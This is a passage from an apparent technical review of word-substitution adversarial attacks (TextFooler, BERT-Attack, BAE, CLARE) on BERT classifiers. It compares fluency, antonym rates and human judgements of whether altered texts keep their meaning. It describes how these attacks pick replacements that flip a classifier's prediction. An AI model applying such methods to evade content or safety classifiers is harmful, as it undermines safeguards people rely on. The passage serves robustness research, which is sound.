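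| Texts | AG News: perplexity | AG News: added errors | Yelp: perplexity | Yelp: added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 62.8 | – | 51.5 | – |
| TextFooler | 331.3 | 1.43 | 163.3 | 1.23 |
| TextFooler with GPT-2 filter | 144.6 | 1.07 | 90.0 | 1.21 |
| BERT-Attack | 90.6 | 0.25 | 90.8 | 0.27 |
| CLARE | 86.0 | 0.17 | 83.5 | 0.25 |

CLARE had the lowest perplexity and added the fewest errors on both datasets, as well as on MNLI and on QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. But its perplexity was only slightly lower than BERT-Attack's on most datasets, and on SST-2 it was almost the same as the filtered TextFooler's (137.4 against 137.5).

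BERT-Attack changed fewer words than the filtered TextFooler on Yelp, MNLI and QNLI, but its perplexity was close to TextFooler's. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore concede that using contextualized embeddings "does not appear to guarantee better fluency". BERT-Attack did better on error counts. On Yelp, where the two attacks had almost the same perplexity, the filtered TextFooler added more than four times as many errors.

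### Better words or fewer changes

TextFooler changed 23.3% of the words in its AG News stories, BERT-Attack 7.9% and CLARE 6.1%. An attack that changes fewer words will usually have lower perplexity, even if its replacements are no better. To separate the two effects, we can divide the rise in the logarithm of perplexity by the modification rate:

cost = [ln(perplexity after) − ln(perplexity before)] / percentage of words changed

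The logarithm is appropriate because each replacement multiplies perplexity by some factor, and logarithms turn the product of these factors into a sum. For TextFooler on AG News, log perplexity rises by ln(331.3 / 62.8) / 23.3, or 0.071, per percentage point of tokens modified. These figures are calculated from the published averages, and Li, Zhang and colleagues don't report them.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TextFooler with GPT-2 filter | BERT-Attack | CLARE |
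|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.052 |
| Yelp | 0.070 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.047 |
| MNLI | 0.071 | 0.033 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| QNLI | 0.075 | 0.035 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

BERT-Attack and CLARE have 24% to 43% less effect on perplexity per changed word than TextFooler, so contextual candidates seem to fit their sentences better than unfiltered synonyms. But much of the difference in raw perplexity comes from changing fewer words. If TextFooler had changed only 7.9% of the words in AG News, with the same effect per word, its perplexity would have been about 110 instead of 331.3, much closer to BERT-Attack's 90.6.

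CLARE has no consistent advantage over BERT-Attack by this measure. On AG News, each of its changes raises perplexity more on average, and its lower overall perplexity comes entirely from making fewer changes. Tests of CLARE's separate actions suggest why. On AG News, the measure is 0.040 with only Replace allowed, below BERT-Attack's 0.046, but 0.055 with only Insert and 0.067 with only Merge. Inserting and merging words lets CLARE fool the classifier more often, but the resulting text is less predictable under GPT-2.

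BERT-Attack and CLARE also added fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler per word changed. Given an average story length of 46 words, TextFooler added about one error for every 7 or 8 words it changed, BERT-Attack one for every 15 and CLARE one for every 17. On MNLI, BERT-Attack added about a tenth as many errors per word changed as TextFooler.

The calculation has several limits. The effect of changes may not be linear, since two adjacent odd words may have more or less than twice the effect of one. Insert and Merge also change the number of tokens averaged to compute perplexity. An average perplexity can depend heavily on a few extreme texts. When Wang and colleagues repeated only the last token of each Wikipedia text, perplexity rose for 70% of the texts, but the average fell from 412 to 235.

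The most serious limit is that each average covers only the texts on which that attack succeeded. Liu and colleagues' tests of PDBS, the version of CLARE with a wider search, show how this can mislead. PDBS succeeded on 87.7% of AG News stories with their new score and 72.1% with CLARE's score. Average perplexity was 84.7 with the new score and 79.2 with CLARE's, so CLARE's score appeared to produce more fluent text. But on the 672 stories where PDBS succeeded with CLARE's score, the new score gave an average perplexity of 73.6. The new score looked worse overall only because it also succeeded on harder stories, which needed more changes.

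This selection effect probably works against CLARE in its own comparison, because CLARE succeeded on more AG News stories than BERT-Attack or TextFooler. Li, Zhang and colleagues partly addressed the problem by varying the attacks' thresholds and plotting success rate against perplexity. CLARE had the best trade-off, but the plot doesn't compare the attacks on the same texts.

### Filtering and scoring with the same model

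The filtered TextFooler loses the least fluency per change on all four datasets. However, its filter keeps only the 20% of candidates with the lowest perplexity under small GPT-2, the same model that scores the finished texts, so this result may not show that a synonym table with a fluency filter beats a masked language model.

LanguageTool gives a different ranking. On AG News, the filtered attack still added about one error per nine changed words, not much better than ordinary TextFooler and clearly worse than BERT-Attack. A fair test of the filter would need to compute the final score with a different language model from the one used for filtering.

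The filter also cut the attack's success rate from 56.1% to 23.1% on AG News and from 77.0% to 34.0% on Yelp. The texts on which it still succeeded were probably the easiest to attack, which would further lower its measured perplexity. A synonym table seldom offers a word that GPT-2 assigns a high probability and that also changes the classifier's prediction.

Later attacks have the same circularity in their search. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that replaces words with synonyms and receives only the victim model's predicted class. It chooses among altered texts using a weighted sum that includes the change in GPT-2 perplexity and whether LanguageTool finds additional errors, so good results on either measure are partly due to the attack's design. Guo and colleagues also had a large language model assess the texts, which is a more independent check, but the attacks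 they assessed this way receive only the predicted class, unlike BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE.

### CLARE without its probability threshold

The most direct evidence that a masked language model improves fluency comes from a test that removes its influence. On AG News, Li, Zhang and colleagues ran CLARE without its probability threshold, drawing candidates at random but keeping the similarity check. They also ran it with the threshold and no similarity check.

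| Version of CLARE | Success (%) | Words changed (%) | Perplexity | Added errors | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.1 | 6.1 | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Without the probability threshold | 95.7 | 6.8 | 162.8 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Without the similarity check | 82.4 | 6.9 | 86.8 | 0.13 | 0.70 |

Without the probability threshold, perplexity nearly doubled and the number of added errors quadrupled, although the share of words changed stayed almost the same. The loss of fluency per percentage point of words changed rose from 0.052 to 0.140, about twice TextFooler's. Fewer changes can't explain this difference, so the masked language model clearly selects words that fit better than random ones. But random tokens are a much weaker alternative than synonyms, and many are only fragments of words. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether contextual candidates are more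 fluent than those from a good synonym table.

The run without the similarity check confirms that these measures barely reflect changes in meaning. Sentence similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.70, but perplexity stayed almost the same and the number of added errors fell slightly.

### Scores for BAE and a second test of BERT-Attack

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks* also reports scores for BAE's replace-only mode and other attacks on BERT classifiers from the TextAttack library. Each cell gives the GPT-2 perplexity of the altered texts, then the attack success rate. RTE is a small natural language inference dataset.

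| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 539, 95.2% | 347, 69.6% | 351, 66.4% |
| QNLI | 211, 80.6% | 102, 70.2% | 60, 40.0% |
| MNLI | 577, 92.3% | 290, 92.4% | 360, 70.0% |
| RTE | 972, 79.6% | 443, 68.0% | 259, 64.7% |
| AG News | 334, 79.0% | 118, 29.9% | 78, 17.1% |

Both contextual attacks had lower perplexity than TextFooler on all five datasets. On AG News, they also succeeded far less often, so their averages may cover only the stories that were easiest to attack. The MNLI comparison is more convincing, because TextFooler and BERT-Attack succeeded on almost the same share of texts and BERT-Attack's perplexity was half as high. Without modification rates, we can't tell how much of the difference in perplexity comes from better word choices rather than fewer changes.

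The results don't show whether masking the original word, as BAE does, gives more fluent candidates than leaving it visible, as BERT-Attack does. BAE had lower perplexity than BERT-Attack on three datasets and higher perplexity on two, and its success rate was lower on all five.

The same experiments include Charmer, an attack that changes individual characters instead of whole words. It succeeded on 98.5% of AG News stories, and the altered stories had a perplexity of 161, less than half of TextFooler's 334. By this measure, stories with a few misspellings were more fluent than stories with correctly spelled synonyms. The paper warns against using perplexity to judge whether readers would notice an attack.

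## Dictionary checks of the candidates: synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words

A dictionary offers a fairly direct test of whether a replacement means the same as the original word, which perplexity and grammar checks don't show. A program can look up whether each candidate is a synonym of the original word, an antonym, another form of the same word or none of these. Chiang and Lee ran this test on candidates from BERT and from counter-fitted embeddings, and found few antonyms and only slightly more synonyms.

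### Why a masked language model proposes antonyms

With the last word masked, "The food was good" and "The food was bad" become the same input, so BERT gives the same predictions for both. If "tasty" is high on the list, it is a suitable replacement in the first sentence but reverses the meaning of the second. A better model would have the same problem, because the masked input doesn't include the only word that differs between the two sentences.

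More context helps a masked language model rule out antonyms if it repeats what the missing word expressed. But BAE starts with the words whose deletion most lowers the victim model's confidence, and the rest of the text tends not to repeat what those words express. The masked language model therefore has the least evidence against an antonym in those positions.

BERT-Attack leaves the word in the input, which gives BERT more information, but nothing in BERT's training rewards it for proposing synonyms. Of the positions that BERT has to predict during training, 10% show the original word and another 10% show a random one. Suppose a model had learned this task perfectly. If it receives the word w in the context c, Bayes' rule gives the probability it should assign to any other word v:

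P(v | w, c) = p(v | c) / (V × p(w | c) + 1)

Here p(v | c) is the probability of v in masked prediction and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the same for every v, so a perfect model would rank the alternatives in the same order whether or not the original word was visible. In the invented example of the friendly waiter, masked prediction gave "rude" a probability of 0.05 and "polite" 0.03, so a perfect model would still rank "rude" above "polite" with "friendly" in the input.

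In practice, BERT proposes words closer to the original when it can see that word, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of the strong wine. This is probably a side effect of how the network represents words. If words that occur in similar contexts have similar internal vectors, a visible "good" raises the scores of all words whose vectors are similar to its own. Antonyms also occur in similar contexts, so their scores would rise along with those of synonyms.

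The designers of both attacks knew about the problem. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "bad" for "good", and Li, Ma and colleagues concede in their conclusion that candidates "can sometimes be antonyms or irrelevant to the original words". But elsewhere in the paper, Li, Ma and colleagues call all the candidates reasonable and consistent with the original sentence, because testing more of them per position lowered sentence similarity by less than 2%. That conclusion follows only if the similarity score reliably falls when one word changes the meaning.

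### What a list of 30 candidates contains

Chiang and Lee started from AG News stories that TextFooler had altered to fool a BERT classifier. For each of the roughly 50,000 words TextFooler had replaced, they generated 30 candidates by masked prediction, 30 by unmasked prediction and 30 from the nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. They removed punctuation and word fragments from BERT's lists, then sorted the candidates with WordNet, a dictionary database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word.

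In "I highly recommend it", for instance, "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "commend". In "The travel agent recommends not to travel", the word means to push for something, and the synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". Chiang and Lee used NLTK to pick each word's sense from its sentence, and counted synonyms in the right sense separately from those in a wrong one. The table gives the average number of each kind in a list of 30.

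| Source of candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| Unmasked prediction | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |

The masked lists averaged 0.06 antonyms each, so at most 6% of them contained one. At most 8% contained a synonym in the right sense, and BERT proposed about three antonyms for every four such synonyms. Leaving the word visible raised the number of right-sense synonyms by 75%, but it also raised the number of antonyms by 50% and doubled the number of word forms. This fits the idea that a visible word leads BERT to propose related words of every kind, including opposites.

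Counter-fitted embeddings supplied the most synonyms and no antonyms, which counter-fitting was designed to exclude. The sampled words also favour this source. TextFooler can replace a word only if its table holds a usable neighbour, so the sample leaves out words like "cybersecurity", which only the contextual attacks could replace.

These counts don't show the expected benefit of contextual prediction, which was to avoid synonyms in the wrong sense, such as "broke" for "poor" in a sentence about a restaurant. Of the synonyms that BERT proposed, 18% had the right sense with masked prediction and 19% with unmasked prediction. The share was also 18% for the counter-fitted table, which ignores the sentence. Chiang and Lee made a similar count for PWWS, the attack that takes its replacements from WordNet without regard to sense, and found 18% or 21%, depending on which of two tallies in their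 paper is used.

If BERT's use of context helped it find the right sense, its share should be higher than the others, but the comparison relies on NLTK to identify that sense. If NLTK often picks the wrong sense, all the sources will look equally poor, even if BERT's synonyms suit their sentences better. The shares are nearly identical, so this may have happened.

### What the "others" are

More than nine in ten candidates from every source fell into the last column. Chiang and Lee consider most of these invalid because a word that isn't a synonym is unlikely to preserve the meaning. They did not have people check this, and they acknowledge that human judgements of the "others" would be useful.

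The size of the column is limited evidence about BERT, because WordNet has few or no synonyms for some words. It has only one for "recommend" in the sense used in a film review, so even a perfect source would have to fill most of the other 29 places with something else. Names usually have none, and news stories are full of names. Chiang and Lee don't report what share of the available synonyms each source found, which would be more informative. Their average also covers all 30 places, so it doesn't show whether BERT's top five suggestions are better than the rest.

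Their sample lists give a better idea of the quality. One story has the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". These are some of the candidates for three of its words:

| Word | Masked prediction | Unmasked prediction | Counter-fitted embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | google, ukrainian, baltimore, the, with | personal, independent, billionaire, public | confidential, secretive, camera, soldier |
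| Team | fund, sponsor, company, helicopter, planet | crew, group, firm, ballot, weekend | squad, group, appliance, computers |
| Sets | estimated, announced, predicted, larsen | announces, establishes, declares, draws | defines, determines, gambling, toys |

The candidates from unmasked prediction are the best of the three for this headline. "Second Independent Crew Announces Launch Date" reports almost the same news as the original, although a synonym dictionary is unlikely to pair "announces" with "sets". The same column also contains "public", the opposite of "private". Most of the candidates from masked prediction would fit a news headline, but not this one. Nearly half of those for "Private" are function words like "the" and "with". The counter-fitted table includes "gambling" and "toys" because "sets" has other meanings in other contexts.

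The "others" range from good substitutes to absurd ones, and the count doesn't show how many there are of each. Sorting errors are probably a minor problem. PWWS uses only words that WordNet lists as synonyms, so none of its replacements should count as "others", yet 6.7% to 9.4% did, depending on the victim model. Errors at that rate can't explain why over 90% of the candidates fall into this category.

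### Whether the search picks out antonyms

An attack tests many candidates but uses only one, so antonyms that are rare among the candidates could still be common in the finished texts. Suppose 6% of the candidate lists contain one antonym among 30 words. An attack that chose at random would use an antonym in about 0.2% of its replacements, but this would rise to 6% if it chose the antonym whenever one was available.

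The greedy search could come close to that upper figure in sentiment analysis. It selects candidates by their effect on the victim model, and replacing a word of praise with its antonym lowers the probability of "positive" more than most other substitutions. This effect should be stronger for better classifiers. A good classifier gives the same answer for a true synonym, so a larger share of the candidates that change its prediction also change the correct answer.

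CLARE is the most exposed to choosing antonyms, because it always takes the most damaging candidate and has no antonym list. BERT-Attack may stop at a synonym if that already changes the prediction. BAE returns the successful sentence most similar to the original, which helps only if the sentence encoder rates antonyms lower than synonyms. Chiang and Lee's tests of such filters give reason to doubt that it does.

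Chiang and Lee also sorted the replacements in finished attacks on AG News. BAE was the only attack they counted that uses a masked language model, so there are no equivalent figures for BERT-Attack or CLARE. The table compares the replacements in attacks on a BERT classifier with the raw candidates, in percentages.

| | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Others |
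|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked candidates | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 96.4 |
| BAE's replacements | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 7.7 | 89.4 |
| Counter-fitted candidates | 0.7 | 3.4 | 0 | 5.2 | 90.7 |
| TextFooler's replacements | 0.8 | 3.3 | 0 | 5.0 | 90.9 |

BAE used eight antonyms in 2,380 replacements. Over all four victim models that Chiang and Lee examined, it used 26 in 11,509, or 0.23%, which is about what random choice from the lists would give. On news topics, the evidence therefore contradicts the claim that antonyms are frequent in finished attacks, and it gives no sign that the search favors them. The comparison with random choice is rough because Chiang and Lee generated the lists for the words that TextFooler replaced, which were not the same words that BAE replaced.

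The share of right-sense synonyms was three times as high among BAE's replacements as among the masked candidates, and the share of word forms was four times as high. BAE's filters for part of speech and sentence similarity may explain this, since they remove many unrelated words. TextFooler's replacements have almost exactly the same make-up as its candidates. TextFooler's counter-fitted table offers nearly three times as many right-sense synonyms as masked prediction, but BAE and TextFooler use them equally rarely, in fewer than one replacement in a hundred.

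AG News is also unlikely to yield many antonyms. Replacing "rising" with "falling" doesn't change the topic of a story, so an antonym gives the search no special advantage. Many of the words that decide a topic are nouns and names with no opposite.

### Sentiment data

Film and restaurant reviews would be a much better test, but Chiang and Lee's counts for reviews cover only TextFooler, which takes its candidates from counter-fitted embeddings. They found no antonyms among 3,599 replacements on SST-2 and 21 among 131,914 on IMDB. These figures show that counter-fitting works on reviews as well as news, but not what an attack would do with BERT's candidates.

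Yoo and Qi provide indirect evidence about antonyms. Their attack A2T-MLM tries BERT's top 20 candidates at each position and requires the same part of speech and a sentence similarity of at least 0.9. It has no antonym filter, and the part-of-speech check allows "good" to be replaced with "bad" because both are adjectives. If the attack puts antonyms into reviews, training a classifier on the altered reviews should make it worse at recognising sentiment, including in reviews from other sources. Yoo and Qi tested this by training BERT classifiers on one set of reviews and measuring their accuracy on another.

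| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training (%) | With synonyms from embeddings (%) | With candidates from BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Yelp | 92.1 | 92.5 | 90.7 |
| MR | Yelp | 90.6 | 88.5 | 85.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 88.3 | 89.2 | 85.0 |

Training on BERT's candidates lowered accuracy in all three cases, by up to 5.3 points, and always did worse than training on synonyms from embeddings. Mislabelled reviews would be expected to lower accuracy, but replacements that merely make a review incoherent could lower it too. The effect was smaller for RoBERTa classifiers, which lost 0.5 points when trained on MR and 1.5 on Yelp, and gained 0.4 on IMDB. The results fit Yoo and Qi's view that masked language models often propose words that change the meaning, but they can't show how many of those words are antonyms.

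### Replacements that no antonym list would catch

The examples printed in attack papers show ways that a substitution can change a text's meaning without using an antonym. Because these examples were selected, they can't show how often such changes happen.

In one BERT-Attack example from natural language inference, the premise is "Some rooms have balconies" and the hypothesis is that all of the rooms have them. The dataset's label is contradiction, since "some" normally suggests "not all". BERT-Attack changed "some" to "many", and the classifier switched to neutral. "Many" also suggests "not all", so most readers would probably still choose contradiction. But the meaning has changed, because if only two of a hotel's hundred rooms have balconies, the original premise is true and the altered one is false.

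Li, Ma and colleagues also give the example of a film review in which "I highly recommend it" becomes "I inordinately recommend it". The new word means "excessively", which doesn't suit a recommendation, but the review remains positive. In a third example, a hostile review complains about changes made to make the "story" more horrible, and BERT-Attack replaced "story" with "plot". The classifier switched from negative to positive although the meaning stayed the same, which is the result the attack was designed to produce. A check based on strict synonyms might still put "plot" among the "others".

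CLARE's change of "impact" to "enhance" reverses the meaning of "did not impact our service at all" without using an antonym. "Impact" implies harm here, so the original means that the service was not harmed, while the altered version means that it was not improved. No dictionary would list the two words as opposites, because the opposition depends on the sentence.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also print an example from DBpedia, an article explaining that the name Honda Crossroad "refers to two specific types of SUVs made by Honda". CLARE changed "types" to "manufacturers", and the classifier changed the article's label from transportation to companies. The new sentence makes no sense, but "manufacturers" is a typical word in articles about companies. The search selects words associated with a rival class. In reviews, the opposite of a word of praise fits that description, but in encyclopedia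 articles and news stories the selected word is more likely to be a term from another topic. This may be why BAE fooled news classifiers with so few antonyms.

A substitution can also change the meaning of a text without changing its correct label. One premise expresses the hope that Wall Street will take steps "to address these issues". CLARE replaced "address" with "eliminate", which is a far more ambitious goal. The hypothesis, that Wall Street faces issues that need attention, still follows from the altered premise, so the classifier's change from entailment to neutral was an error.

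To avoid choosing examples that suited their argument, Chiang and Lee printed the first and last successful attacks in their dataset for each method. In BAE's first attack, the name of the firm "Turner Newall" became "Turner network". In its last, arthritis patients who "take Bextra or Celebrex" instead "take cd or i", and "cardiovascular problems" became "cardiovascular harm". Only "harm" comes close to the meaning of the word it replaced. None of the replacements is an antonym, and most of the replaced words are names, for which BERT had little chance of finding an equivalent.

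### Insertions that change the meaning

Inserted words have no original word to check them against in a dictionary, so Chiang and Lee's counts don't cover the insertions that BAE and CLARE make.

An inserted adjective usually narrows the word it describes. This makes an ordinary statement claim more, as when "she heard a noise" becomes "she heard a loud noise", but makes a statement claim less when the adjective follows a negative word. In one of CLARE's premises, a woman snaps her fingers and repeats a word, "but nothing happened". CLARE changed this to "but nothing unexpected happened", which rules out only unexpected events, while the original rules out any event.

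The hypothesis for this premise is that the woman became frustrated when the spell didn't work. The original answer was neutral, and the classifier switched to contradiction. If the woman expected the spell to work, the new premise suggests that it did. Contradiction is then a defensible answer, and the attack may have changed the correct class without removing a word.

A negation can also keep an inserted word from changing the meaning. A reviewer of a noodle soup wrote that the broth "doesn't just taste like hot water". CLARE inserted "bland" after "taste", and elsewhere in the review it changed "fast" to "awfully fast". The reviewer still praises the broth, because "doesn't" applies to "bland" as well, and "awfully fast" still means very fast. The classifier nevertheless rated the edited review as negative, apparently because "bland" and "awfully" have negative associations, regardless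 of how the sentences use them.

Other insertions change the facts. CLARE changed a review saying the food "has always been consistently good" to "has always been looking consistently good", which praises the food's appearance instead of its taste. In an article about a New York clothing shop called Yellow Rat Bastard, CLARE added "Mall" to the name, and the classifier changed the article's label from company to building. The new label is at least partly reasonable, because a mall is a building.

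Insertions tend to have high sentence similarity even when they change the meaning. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's attacks on BERT classifiers, BAE's insertions had average similarities of 0.86 to 0.96 across the seven datasets, compared with 0.76 to 0.87 for its replacements. They attribute this to the altered text keeping all the original words in their original order, but an insertion can do that and still change the meaning, as in "nothing unexpected happened".

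## What human readers judged

All three teams that designed these attacks had people read the altered texts and reported good results. Other researchers later found that readers often disagreed that the new words kept the meaning, and that they gave many altered reviews the opposite label. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers showed readers different material and asked them different questions.

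### The designers' own studies

Garg and Ramakrishnan took 100 texts from each of three sentiment datasets and shuffled them with the altered versions that had fooled a BERT classifier. Three annotators marked every text as positive or negative. After reading 50 other original texts to get a sense of the data, they also rated how natural each text was, from 1 (sure it was adversarial) to 5 (sure it was original). The table shows the range of sentiment accuracy over the three datasets and the average naturalness rating on one of them.

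| Texts | Correct sentiment (%) | Naturalness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 90.3–95.7 | 4.26 |
| TextFooler | 79.1–83.1 | 3.17 |
| BAE-R | 84.3–85.2 | 3.91 |
| BAE-R+I | 79.3–83.8 | 3.71 |

The annotators clearly found BAE's texts more natural than TextFooler's. The difference in sentiment accuracy is less certain. BAE-R led TextFooler by 1.2 to 6.1 points, but of the attacked texts, the annotators saw only the successful ones. Judging by BAE-R's success rates on sentiment data, each of its accuracy figures is probably based on 45 to 70 texts, which gives a margin of error of about nine points. Inserting words as well as replacing them lowered both naturalness and sentiment accuracy, although it raised the average sentence similarity.

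The study tested whether altered texts kept their labels, but not whether they kept their meaning. Nobody compared an altered text with its original, so replacing "great" with "decent" did not count against the attack as long as the review still seemed positive.

Li, Ma and colleagues used 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets, IMDB film reviews and MNLI. Three annotators labelled a shuffled mix, and a majority vote decided each label. The annotators also scored grammar and meaning, and the table gives their average scores.

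| Dataset | Texts | Label accuracy | Meaning | Grammar (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Original | 0.90 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| MNLI | BERT-Attack | 0.70 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| IMDB | Original | 0.91 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 0.85 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Chance could explain the 6-point fall on IMDB, but not the 20-point fall on MNLI. Li, Ma and colleagues point out that an MNLI premise and hypothesis share many words, so changing one of them makes the pair hard to judge. BERT-Attack also filtered out antonyms only on sentiment tasks, which may have contributed to the difference. A film review also gives readers far more unaltered text to go by.

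The scores for meaning are hard to interpret. If they measured how well a text kept the meaning of its original, the unaltered texts should have received full marks, yet they averaged 3.9 and 4.1. The annotators may have rated how much sense each text made on its own. In that case, the small drop after the attack shows that the altered texts remained intelligible, but not that they kept their original meaning.

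The human readers in BERT-Attack's evaluation compared its output only with original texts, not with the output of another attack, so their ratings can't show whether contextual candidates are better than synonyms from a fixed table.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared CLARE with TextFooler on 300 AG News stories that both had altered successfully. Five crowd workers per story saw the original and the two altered versions, and said which altered version was closer to the original in meaning and which was more fluent and grammatical.

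| Question | Preferred CLARE (%) | Neutral (%) | Preferred TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer in meaning | 56.1 | 28.1 | 15.8 |
| More fluent and grammatical | 42.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 |

CLARE's lead is far too wide to be chance, but readers could prefer one version to another even if neither kept the meaning. The neutral answer on the form was "Both equally well/badly", so it covered pairs in which both versions had lost the meaning.

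CLARE also made fewer changes, altering about three words in an average story, compared with eleven for TextFooler. Changing three words will usually leave a story closer to the original than changing eleven, even if each of the three is a worse substitute.

The instructions told workers to ignore differences in names and numbers when they compared meaning, although names and numbers make up much of what a news story reports. CLARE's change of "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee" would not have counted as a change in meaning. Neither would TextFooler's changes to names, such as turning the headline "Padres Blank Dodgers" into "Dodger Blank Yanks". The rule made both attacks look better at keeping the meaning, and we can't tell which benefited more.

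Workers also assigned each altered story to one of the four news categories. They agreed with the dataset's label for 68.0% of CLARE's stories and 70.1% of TextFooler's. They agreed for only 71% of unaltered stories, which Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute to overlap between categories, such as business with science and technology. Because agreement was this low even for unaltered stories, CLARE's three-point drop is weak evidence about how often the attack changed a story's topic.

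### Single changes, with and without their context

Hauser and colleagues had crowd workers judge one change at a time. For each of four attacks, they collected 100 pairs of original and replacement words. Ten workers rated each pair by how strongly they agreed that replacing the first word with the second generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. For another 100 changes per attack, five workers compared the original and altered text within an 11-word window, with the changed word highlighted. The scale ran from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), and 5 meant "somewhat agree".

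| Attack | Word pair alone: mean | Word pair alone: above 5 (%) | In context: mean | In context: above 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22 | 3.47 | 24 |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21 | 2.70 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4 | 2.55 | 7 |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0 | 1.85 | 3 |

For every attack, including TextFooler, workers on average disagreed that the change kept the meaning. BERT-Attack and BAE did worst, both with and without context.

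Showing workers the context lowered the average for PWWS by more than a point, as one would expect of an attack that picks WordNet synonyms without regard to sense. It raised the averages for BERT-Attack and BAE by 0.28 and 0.21. Contextual attacks were meant to have this advantage, since their replacements suit the sentence better than they suit the isolated word. But the gains were small, and both attacks still scored below TextFooler. The comparison is also rough, because the changes that workers rated in context differed from those they rated as bare pairs.

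BERT-Attack's higher ratings fit the argument for leaving the original word visible, since BAE masks it. But the two attacks also differ in other ways. In these runs, BAE succeeded on far fewer texts and used much rarer words. Half of BAE's replacements on AG News appeared at most four times in the classifier's 120,000 training stories, while the median BERT-Attack replacement appeared 344 times. Some of the replacements that workers rated were only fragments of words, which they were asked on the form to imagine in place of the original.

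In a trial run of the questionnaire, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added a note explaining that both words fit "Today was a (good/bad) day" but that the meaning clearly changes. They also planted test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch", or "help" and "hindrance", and rejected workers who gave strange answers. Other studies may have the same problem, because without such precautions, readers asked about meaning can easily rate whether a word fits the sentence instead. This mistake would favour attacks that use masked language models, which are good at finding words that fit.

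### From single changes to whole attacks

Most attacks change several words, so ratings of single changes don't directly show how many altered texts keep their meaning. Hauser and colleagues called a change valid if its average rating reached a threshold, and an attack valid if all its changes were valid. They then estimated the share of valid attacks as

P(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words and q is the share of single changes that pass. With the threshold at 5, q comes from the ratings in context. The table shows how quickly qⁱ falls.

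| Attack | One change (%) | Two changes (%) | Three changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| BERT-Attack | 7 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| BAE | 3 | 0.1 | 0.003 |

If 7% of BERT-Attack's changes pass, two independent changes both pass 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49% of the time. Averaging over the numbers of words that each attack actually changed gave estimates of about 4% valid attacks for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

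Nearly all the valid attacks in this estimate change a single word. Suppose, with invented shares, that 20% of BERT-Attack's successes change one word, 20% change two and the rest change three or more. One-word attacks then contribute 1.4 percentage points of the 1.5% total, two-word attacks 0.1 and all the others about 0.02. The result therefore depends mainly on the share of one-word attacks and the pass rate of their changes.

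That pass rate comes from seven passes in only 100 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. At 14%, with the same invented shares, a little over 3% of the attacks would be valid.

The calculation also assumes that changes pass or fail independently. Hauser and colleagues concede that this isn't true, because each change affects the ones that follow, but they argue that the assumption makes their estimate too generous. All the attacks except PWWS, they say, make the final change in a way that keeps the sentence as similar as possible to the original, so that change is generally weaker. They also assume that a reader who finds several changes in one sentence is less likely to say that the meaning survived, even if each change would pass alone.

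The point about final changes seems to work against their conclusion. In a one-word attack, the only change is also the final one. If final changes are milder than the rest, one-word attacks should pass more often than the average change does. Because those attacks supply nearly all the valid ones, the estimate would then be too low. The description also doesn't match the published BERT-Attack, which stops at the first successful candidate without comparing similarities, although the TextAttack version may choose differently.

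Changes in the same text may also tend to pass or fail together, because some sentences have several words with good substitutes and others have none. If changes passed 14% of the time in half of the texts and never in the other half, the average would still be 7%, but 1% of two-word attacks would be valid instead of 0.5%. If all the changes in a text passed or failed together, 7% of attacks would be valid, provided that attacks with few changes are no better than the rest. Valid attacks could therefore be several times more common than estimated and still be rare.

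The definition of a valid attack contributes as much to the low percentage as the arithmetic does. One failed change makes the whole attack invalid, even if it alters only a minor detail in a review that is still plainly positive. Passing is also hard. If four workers "somewhat agree" and one is neutral, the average is 4.8 and the change fails. Hauser and colleagues don't report how workers rated known synonyms in context, so we can't tell how high a good replacement would have scored. The estimate describes how rarely these attacks meet a strict standard of meaning preservation, and it doesn't imply that 98% of BERT-Attack's texts have the wrong label.

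### A survey of 378 readers

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the only one of these studies that covers BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE together. The researchers recruited 378 adults, 178 through advertisements on channels such as LinkedIn and university networks and the rest through Prolific, a paid survey platform. The participants included 136 native or bilingual English speakers, 183 people with professional proficiency and 59 with limited working proficiency.

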